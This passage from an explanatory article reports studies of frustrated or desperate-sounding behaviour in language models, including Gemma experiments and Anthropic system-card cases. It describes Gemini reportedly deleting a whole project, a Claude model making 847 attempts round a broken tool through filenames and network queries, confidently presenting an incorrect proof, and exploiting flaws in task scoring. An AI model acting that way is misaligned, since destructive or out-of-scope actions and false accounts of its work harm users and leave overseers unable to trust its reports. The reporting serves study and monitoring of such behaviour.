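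The researchers traced Gemma's behaviour to the training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model. They gave base and chat versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo the same neutral openings to continue. Gemma's chat version introduced strong frustration in 6% of continuations and its base version in 2%, while the chat versions of Qwen and OLMo never did. Further training on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies, using direct preference optimisation, cut Gemma's rate of highly frustrated replies from 35% to 0.3%. Reassuring prompts had helped less, leaving 10.5% of replies highly frustrated in three-turn conversations. Because so little training can remove this trait, it is a poor basis for predicting how the next version of Gemma will behave.

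All three researchers have ties to Anthropic, whose model rated the replies and whose models were rated as calm. A second judge, GPT-5-mini, gave ratings within one point of the first judge's on 78% of a sample of 260 replies, so bias in the ratings is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A more important limit is that the study measured only what the models wrote. On a puzzle with no solution, giving up is correct, however unhappily the model writes about it. Soligo and colleagues mention reports of Gemini deleting a whole project after a similar outburst, but their experiment couldn't test for this because the models had nothing to delete.

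Claude models can also sound desperate when a failure lasts much longer. Anthropic describes an example in its April 2026 system card, or testing report, for Claude Mythos Preview. The model needed a command-line tool to answer a simple question, but the tool returned no output. The model made 847 attempts, including writing its output into filenames and sending it through network queries. One of its code comments read "This is getting desperate", and towards the end it drafted and redrafted an apology.

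Most of these attempts were probably not exact repeats, so a detector that looks for identical calls might have missed them. The model would have served the user better by stopping after a few attempts and reporting that the tool was broken. The seven rejections in Soligo and colleagues' test may have been too few to produce distress in a Claude model, although they tested a different Claude model from this one.

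Anthropic also measured patterns of activity inside the model that it associates with words such as "desperate". During the 847 attempts, the "frustrated" pattern peaked early and the "desperate" one built up gradually. In another run, the model tried to prove an inequality that could not be proved. The "desperate" pattern fell when the model settled for a trivial case. The model then reworked that case 56 times before confidently presenting an incorrect proof. Such patterns sometimes rose before the model exploited a flaw in how a task was scored. Developers might be able to use them to notice when a run is going wrong, though they don't show that the model feels anything. Anthropic continued to track signs of emotion in its later card for Claude Sonnet 5.

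The Mythos Preview card also describes *answer thrashing*, a loop inside the model's own text. The model writes a different word or number from the intended one, identifies the mistake and repeats it. It usually recovers, but sometimes submits an empty answer. Anthropic estimates that this happened in about 0.01% of training transcripts, around 70% less often than with Claude Opus 4.6.

In another test, Anthropic ran 200 conversations per model in which the model talked to a copy of itself for 30 turns with no task. Many ended in repetition, but its form changed between versions. About a third of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations ended in streams of joyful affirmations and symbols, which disappeared from the 4.5 generation onwards. Claude Opus 4.6 most often ended by exchanging single emoji, and more than half of Mythos Preview's conversations ended in a circular discussion of why they could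 not end. Anthropic calls these differences "personalities" but says it is unclear whether they are more than trained habits of style. A developer who checked only for Opus 4.1's affirmations would have missed Opus 4.6's emoji exchanges.
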